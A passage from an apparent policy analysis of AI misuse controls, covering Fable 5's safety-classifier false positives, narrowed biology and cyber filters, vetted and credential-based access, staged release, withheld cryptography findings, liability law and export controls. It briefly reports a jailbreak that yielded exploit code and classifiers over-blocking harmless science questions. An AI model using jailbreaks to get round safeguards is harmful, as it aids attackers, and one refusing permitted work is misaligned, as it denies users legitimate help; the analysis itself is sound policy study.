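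Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because it reached only into the safety margin. That reasoning is convincing for the vulnerabilities the jailbreak uncovered, which weaker models could also find, but less so for the code that showed how to exploit one of them, because Anthropic itself classifies exploit development as high-risk.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

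### Why most blocked users are honest

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to attackers. It can make its classifier stricter or more lenient.

| Setting | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Honest sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: stops 90% of attacks and 0.1% of honest sessions | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Medium: stops 99% of attacks and 1% of honest sessions | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
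| Strict: stops 99.9% of attacks and 5% of honest sessions | 99.9 | 0.1 | 49,995 |

At the medium setting, the classifier correctly identifies 99% of attacks and 99% of honest sessions. It still blocks 101 honest sessions for each attack it stops, because honest sessions are far more common.

Moving from the medium setting to the strict one blocks about 44,000 more honest sessions for each additional attack stopped. If each of those blocks does $1 worth of harm to the user, the strict setting is worthwhile only if the average attack would cause more than about $44,000 in damage. If each block does $20 worth of harm, that threshold rises to about $890,000.

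This is a good reason to fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing. Users lose less from a slightly worse answer than from no answer, so the provider can set a wider safety margin. If the filter proves too strict, the provider can loosen it later.

Average false-positive rates can hide how often a classifier blocks harmless questions in particular subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gave Fable 5 120 harmless exam questions in eight subjects. The model blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, economics and computer security. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

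These results suggest that the classifier was reacting to the subject more than to the danger. They don't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, since few people use the model for biology and chemistry exam questions half the time. The test also had no fallback, because the questions went through Claude Code, which returned an error message when the filter fired.

The filters also made it harder for outsiders to assess Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

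### The narrower biology filter

Anthropic knew at launch that the biology filter would block too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People who wanted help with software or finance could use the model in the meantime.

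Harmful and beneficial requests are particularly hard to tell apart in biology because a weapon maker can describe a project in terms similar to those of legitimate research. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom, and scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the organism it protects against.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

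The new filter would trigger about 150 times for every 1,000 times the old one did. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful requests but didn't publish a comparison of how many each version missed, so it's hard to know whether the new one misses more. The exam results suggest that much of the drop could have come from no longer blocking questions that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, such as ones about giraffes.

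Anthropic made a similar change to its cybersecurity filters. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are what customers usually receive. Defenders normally have their own source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help protect open-source projects from attackers, since anyone can read their code.

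### The defenders' objection and vetted access

Security workers have a strong objection to all of these filters. Many of their tasks look like attacks, so the filters can block them, while attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards as law-abiding companies wait. In July 2026, for example, the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of a break-in.

Delay is especially damaging now. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

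Providers say they can serve defenders through vetted access, which gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. In 2025, Anthropic's staff checked by hand whether an applicant was a legitimate organization, followed the company's policies and protected its own systems well. The security check helps keep thieves out of approved accounts. Anthropic also paid outside companies to search black markets for access keys stolen from approved organizations.

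By September 2026, Anthropic had one verification program for life scientists and another for security workers. The security program offered Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also offered business customers a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest patches for a person to review. This product limits what leaves the provider because customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't ask it for anything they like.

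Vetted access works well for a large security company but poorly for the dental practice that Adrian attacked. The practice would probably never apply, and if it discovered an intruder on a Saturday night, it couldn't wait for someone to check its credentials. It would have to rely on a security firm that already had approval. Vetting works better when more of these firms complete it before an emergency.

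### Basing access on the user

Under Wybitul's 2025 proposal, a provider would deliver sensitive answers only to users with the right credentials. The provider would define categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and a classifier would check whether an answer belonged to one of them before the system delivered it. The provider would publish the credential requirements so that people could meet them in advance, and it would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

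The initial version would have only two levels. General programming and everyday questions would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution. An outside company would do the checking, so the AI provider wouldn't have to build its own system.

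The wording of a request matters much less under Wybitul's system. Someone planning to modify a virus might ask which of its surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The question sounds innocent, so a filter that screens for bad intentions would probably let it through. Wybitul's system would classify it as advanced virology however the user phrased it, and an unverified user wouldn't get an answer.

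Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, a small part of the model would learn from all the examples of a topic such as advanced virology, and a gate would learn to switch that part on when the model needed it. Switching it on would trigger the credential check. This could reduce the problem of partly delivered answers, because the check would begin when the model drew on the knowledge. It would also avoid relying on a classifier much less capable than the model. Researchers have had promising results with the training method in small models, but Wybitul had not tested this design in a large one.

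Verification has drawbacks even if the technology works. Somebody has to keep records of who has which credentials, and a provider that combines those records with stored conversations can link a named person to sensitive questions about disease or security. Wybitul acknowledges the privacy problem and also expects unequal access. An independent security researcher or a scientist at an institution the checkers don't recognize might be trustworthy but unable to prove it.

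The title of Wybitul's paper overstates what access controls can do, because credentials show who someone is but not what they will do with an answer. Adrian would have passed the check if he had worked for an approved security company. But the provider would have known his name and employer, which would have made him easier to punish and might have discouraged him from asking.

### Staged release

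In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before offering it more widely. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. According to SC Media, about 200 organizations had access before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. That September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

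The delay gives early users time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers have the same model. But Garrity found released patches for very few AI-discovered flaws, which suggests that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty.

Competitors also limit how long a staged release can protect anyone. If open-weight models are only about six months behind, a developer that delays public release for a year will spend much of that year withholding abilities that attackers can get elsewhere.

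Early users also keep whatever the model gives them, but there are far fewer of them and the provider knows who they are.

### Withholding a result

A developer can also keep a particular finding to itself. Anthropic published one attack on cryptography in July 2026 and withheld another discovery in December, and the two cases show when withholding makes sense.

The July attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a website or message is genuine. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's signature methods. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours, and that the usage cost roughly $100,000.

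The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide their intended security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and later published it with demonstration code. Publishing was a fairly easy decision because nobody was using HAWK yet. Birch (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

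Publication also let other people check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like this is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also said it was a good time to find out which new encryption methods were weak, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

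In its July article, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI found a weakness in a system already in use, and the company soon had to decide. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI announcing that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they kept their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

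Withholding the details does less harm here than it did with the botulinum toxin, where other scientists needed the missing genetic sequence to look for a treatment. A countermeasure already exists. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to resist quantum computers) use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. An organization can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with its old system.

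An administrator with 50 systems to replace may still want to know how urgent the work is, but can't tell which to replace first. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. On December 2, however, the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a notice it issued with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

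The Rupture Brief also objected that two companies and the officials they consult were gaining exclusive knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. The NSA's long silence about EternalBlue gives this concern some support. The present case is better in that the government has publicly urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems.

Keeping a result secret is also not enough if the model that found it can find it again. The companies therefore restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures don't apply to other developers' models, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

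Other laboratories now know that two teams separately found weaknesses, that AI models were able to find them, and that the problem is in the mathematics of the older methods. This knowledge is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, since it gives a competent researcher a reason to keep going and a narrower area to search.

Saying nothing might not have kept the secret for long. In October, Birch had already pointed out that a list of 376 papers released by OpenAI included none on cryptography. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recalls that, before the official warnings appeared, there were rumors that AI companies were withholding such discoveries. Some of the rumors were unfounded, but even those could have prompted an attacker to start looking.

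The announcement was probably worth the risk, because few organizations would rush an expensive change to their encryption without a reason. The announcement helps them only if they finish the change before someone else repeats the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect their own switch to continue into the first half of 2027.

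## Punishment, liability and rules set in advance

Refusals, filters and identity checks hinder honest users as well as attackers. An alternative is to let people have the answer and use the law to punish those who misuse it. Although the punishment comes after the harm, fear of it can deter people beforehand. If Adrian had expected to go to prison, he might not have attacked the dental practice, or even asked for an exploit.

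This is the strongest argument for ex-post enforcement, and it applies even to outputs the provider has already delivered. Adrian had about two weeks after his ban to decide what to do with his programs. The threat of prosecution could still affect that decision, even though changes to the provider's model no longer could.

### When a penalty deters

Say Adrian expects to make $20,000 from the attack and thinks there is a 5% chance that the police will catch him. A $100,000 fine would cost him $5,000 on average, so it would not stop him. Only a penalty that he considered worse than losing $400,000 would deter him. If he thought the police had a 50% chance of catching him, a fine of just over $40,000 would be enough.

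A penalty therefore deters Adrian only if he expects a reasonable chance of getting caught, has money or freedom to lose, and weighs the consequences before he acts. Economists often recommend higher damages when offenders are hard to catch. If an attack does $1 million of harm and only one attacker in 20 ever pays, charging that attacker $20 million makes the average payment per attack equal to the harm. Few attackers have $20 million, but the threat of prison can deter even someone with no savings.

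Some of the most dangerous users are also the hardest to deter. The espionage group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had little reason to fear an American prosecutor. Someone willing to die in an attack has even less. Deterrence works much better on a security consultant with a career to protect, particularly one whose name the provider has verified.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while safety regulation sets rules for their behavior beforehand. He identified four factors that determine which works better. Applied to chatbots, these factors lead to different conclusions for the user and the developer.

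| Factor | The user | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | The user, who knows what the output is for | The developer knows the model, but officials may know more about attackers |
| Ability to pay | Usually far too little for a large harm | Enough for most harms, but perhaps not for a catastrophe |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High for anyone anonymous or abroad | High, because victims may not know which model the attacker used |
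| Administrative cost | Lower for liability, since few users do harm | Lower for regulation if one failure would harm thousands of people |

Knowledge matters because a regulator who can't tell low-risk people from high-risk people has to set one standard for both. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, this makes low-risk people take too much care and high-risk people too little. Liability leaves the decision to whoever knows the risk, and only Adrian knew that he wasn't testing his employer's network.

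Developers also know more than regulators about their own models. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that regulators had limited expertise and access to information, and that developers were best placed to invent new safety practices. Developers' greater knowledge favors liability, but Shavell's model also allows for a danger that only the regulator knows about. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group is looking for a way into a particular kind of power station.

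Liability is less reliable when a developer may be unable to pay damages or may escape a lawsuit. To sue a developer, a victim must first find out whose model the attacker used, which Hugging Face could not do from its own logs. Suppose a victim can show only that an exploit came from one of three equally popular models. Each developer then has a 33% chance of being responsible, and a court that requires more than 50% will make none of them pay. Courts have sometimes divided damages by market share instead, which would compensate the victim here but charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

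Liability can cost less to administer because nobody has to go to court unless harm occurs. Checking millions of honest users to find one Adrian is expensive. But there are only a few leading developers to inspect, and a worm like WannaCry could produce hundreds of thousands of claims.

Shavell concluded that liability works for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. The same division seems sensible for AI. If a model helps someone steal a customer list, a lawsuit may be an adequate remedy. If it could help someone start an epidemic, neither the user nor the developer could pay for the damage.

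### A developer that cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million, so a $50 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer with assets of $1 billion can't pay more than $1 billion. It expects to pay only $10 million, so it will not spend $50 million on the precaution.

In Shavell's 1983 model, a firm chooses the amount of care *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance of a lawsuit if one happens, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The firm therefore behaves as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*), which in the example is $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

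| Developer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after the harm | Expected payment | Does it buy the $50 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion | 100% | $50 million | It breaks even |
| $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | 40% | $40 million | No |

Even a developer rich enough to pay for everything may skip the precaution if victims probably can't trace the harm to its model.

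The example leaves out other things a company could lose, such as its reputation, its customers and perhaps its executives' freedom. These could make a real developer more careful. But for the developer with $1 billion, they would have to be worth another $4 billion to justify the cost of the precaution.

### Insurance, taxes and mandatory safeguards

A law could require the developer to insure itself for the full $10 billion. If the insurer could inspect the developer's safeguards, it would charge about $100 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, before adding its own costs and profit. The developer would then save $50 million by buying the precaution.

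The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $100 million to avoid an expected bill of $10 million. Compulsory insurance can also make developers less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is in place, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. AI misuse is also hard to insure because there is little history of claims, and a single jailbreak could lead to many claims at once.

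A regulator could instead require the precaution. The developer would then have to spend the $50 million even though it could never pay for the harm. This works only if the regulator knows that the precaution exists and is worth the money. If the true risk were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $10 million and the rule would waste $40 million. The precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5%, and estimating a new model's risk that precisely would be hard.

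A third possibility is to tax the developer on the expected harm. A company with $1 billion can pay a $100 million tax and would buy the precaution to avoid the tax, but somebody would still have to estimate the 1% chance of harm.

### Using liability and regulation together

In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to take more. The minimum can therefore be lower than it would be under regulation alone, which saves safer firms money. But liability adds nothing if firms hardly ever pay for the harm they do, and regulation is unnecessary if they always pay in full.

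Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason for using both liability and regulation, which applies even to firms that can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. With a new technology, the firm may have little idea what a court will require. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) used genetic engineering as their example in an earlier version with the same title, but AI fits at least as well.

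In their model, a firm minimizes *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*), where *C* is its spending on care, *A* the expected harm and *R* the chance that a court would find it negligent. Extra care reduces both the harm and the chance of having to pay for it. The firm may take too little care or too much, depending on how *R* changes with care.

These invented figures show both mistakes. Under a vague standard, the firm estimates its chance of losing in court at 55%, 50% and 45% for the three levels of spending. Under a clearer standard, its estimates are 100%, 50% and 2%.

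| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected cost, vague standard | Firm's expected cost, clearer standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $50 million | $32 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $25 million | $45 million | $32.5 million | $32.5 million |
| $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | $39 million | $30.4 million |

Society does best if the firm spends $20 million on care. Under the vague standard the firm spends $10 million, because more care would hardly improve its chances in court. Under the clearer standard it spends $30 million to be almost certain of winning. A legal minimum of $20 million would correct the underspending but not the overspending.

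Like Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues thought the legal minimum should be lower when firms also face lawsuits. In a comment on the 1990 article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) called its main result a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

### The *Progressive* case

A court can also order someone not to share information, but the order is useful only while few people have the information. In the best-known American example, *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned in 1979 to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked. Morland said he had used only public sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that even public facts could endanger national security once combined.

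In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin began from a heavy presumption against prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance, but still sided with the government. He had found important concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts. The second point matters for chatbots, which can also assemble a dangerous answer from harmless-looking public pages.

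Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some "blind alleys," but he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. In AI safety terms, he was judging the article's capability gain.

His main argument was a "disparity of risk." If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, somebody could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war. The same reasoning supports testing a tool before release when nobody can recall it afterwards.

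The injunction lasted about six months. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes how it ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter to a senator that identified public sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers published it. Then a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing a design he had worked out himself. The government gave up, and the magazine published Morland's article in November 1979.

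The lawsuit itself may have revealed something that readers could not have learned from unclassified sources. The Argonne physicists complained that the government's court papers had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct.

### How publication ends a trade secret

Trade-secret law has a more explicit rule for information that has already been disclosed. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. Once the relevant people know it, it is no longer a trade secret, and a court can't protect it as one.

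The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) applied this rule to DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the films on DVDs. DeCSS appeared online in October 1999. In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had displayed the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did.

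The industry's licensing body then sued, which made matters worse. Programmers handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for the best way to spread it. Months earlier, one of them had written in an online discussion that people who had seen the method "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains."

A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop sharing the program, fearing that thieves would otherwise learn to publish stolen secrets as widely as possible. The appeal court held that the order was unjustified because there was no evidence that the information was still secret when Bunner, one of the defendants, posted it. An order against disclosure could not prevent harm if everyone already had the information. The trial judge's worry was reasonable, but an order against Bunner would have done little to deter thieves. Damages against the original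 thief, or prosecution, would be a better deterrent.

A leak does not always end a secret because, as the court noted, a posting may be too obscure or too brief for the information to become generally known. Other judges have been stricter. In an earlier case quoted in FindLaw's *Confidential Trade Secret*, the judge considered a secret posted online to be "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve."

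A court would have had a better chance with Adrian's exploit, because he had not published it. The police could have seized his laptop, and a judge could have ordered him to delete his other copies and punished him if he used one. The AI provider could do none of these things. But someone would first have to identify Adrian and prove what he had, and the order would bind only people within the court's jurisdiction. A determined attacker could still hide a copy.

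### Whether US export rules cover a model's outputs

In June 2026, the US government used export law to force Anthropic to suspend two models. The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning, but Rozenshtein thought it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a license requirement on one company immediately, by letter, without consulting the public first.

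The dispute is over what counts as an export. Suppose a user in Toronto asks a model hosted in the United States for a soup recipe and then for an exploit. If the controlled item is the model's weights, neither answer is an export, because the weights never leave the company's servers. If dangerous outputs are controlled, only the exploit is an export. If using the model remotely counts as an export, both answers are exports.

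Rozenshtein considered model weights the clearest fit, but controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safety problem. The regulations arguably cover outputs because they define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberweapon.

The case for applying export controls to all remote use is weaker. They have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access, which suggests that the existing rules do not clearly cover it. The government could still defend a total ban as a precaution if the model's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs.

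The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objected that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to switching off a whole service. Under any of these interpretations, a license requirement can stop an output only before delivery. Afterwards, prosecutors can use the requirement to seek punishment for the exporter, but the user in Toronto still has the exploit.

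### Legal duties before release and after an incident

Some laws already impose duties on developers before and after they release a model. According to Schuett and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report the most serious incidents to the state.

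US federal policy has relied more on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework under which companies could share advanced models with the government before release. Ten days after the order, the government forced the suspension of Anthropic's models. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council complained that the two sides had negotiated these terms privately, which left other companies without guidance.

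Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for binding rules two days before the suspension. Just Security reported that he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also thought the government should be able to block a model's release if the tests showed it was unacceptably dangerous.

| Measure | Before release | After release or an incident |
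|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety policies and a report on each new model | Report the gravest incidents, usually within 15 days |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Share advanced models voluntarily | |
| Anthropic's terms with the US government | Coordinate on future models | Report malicious activity |
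| Amodei's proposal | Mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block release | |
| Atlantic Council's proposal | Publish the criteria for restricting a model | Written evidence for any emergency order, which expires after 30 days |

A duty that takes effect only after an incident cannot protect the first victims. In the August 2026 attack on print-management software, AI agents broke into the first organization in less than four hours, so a report 15 days later could only have helped others. Duties that apply before release are imperfect too, because people may find a jailbreak that testers missed, as they did with Fable 5.

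Reporting duties also need careful design. The Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if the government can use it to restrict their models. It therefore wanted thresholds for government review that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

Lawmakers must also decide how specific to make the rules. They could require a developer to make its models "safe and secure," or to run a particular test in a particular way. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding more rules as regulators learn, since detailed rules soon become outdated. But broad principles create the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues described. A developer that doesn't know what "safe" means may spend too little on precautions, while a detailed rule would at least set a minimum.

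### The case against prior restraint

Giving officials the power to block something in advance has its own dangers, including ordinary mistakes. Officials will probably be blamed for allowing a harmful release, but few people notice the benefits lost when they block a harmless one. In the *Progressive* case, a researcher found detailed information about hydrogen bombs in a government report on an open library shelf at Los Alamos. Judge Warren kept the injunction in place because the government had declassified the report by accident.

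Warren's "disparity of risk" can also make almost any restriction look reasonable if the possible harm is large enough and nobody asks how likely it is. Blocking a release that would bring $20 million in benefits to avoid a possible $10 billion loss is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 0.2%. The spread of hydrogen bombs that Warren feared has not clearly happened since 1979, which is weak evidence that he overestimated the danger.

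Political abuse is a more serious concern when officials can act in secret. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. Neither point proves the order was political, but without published evidence outsiders had no good way to find out.

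Restrictions can also take useful tools away from people who have done nothing wrong. Bunner said he had posted DeCSS to help users of Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed DVD player. The suspension in June took Mythos 5 away from allied governments that relied on it. Just Security noted that a US presidential memorandum issued that same month said no supplier should be able to disable AI systems that American forces depended on.

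The Atlantic Council proposed requiring "a written finding of broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a public model. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 19 days, but a written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to challenge.

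However, requiring proof of ongoing harm is probably a mistake. By the time officials could document the harm, attackers would already have the outputs that caused it. A better rule would require officials to show that serious and irreversible harm is likely, with the same written evidence and a shorter deadline for renewing the order.
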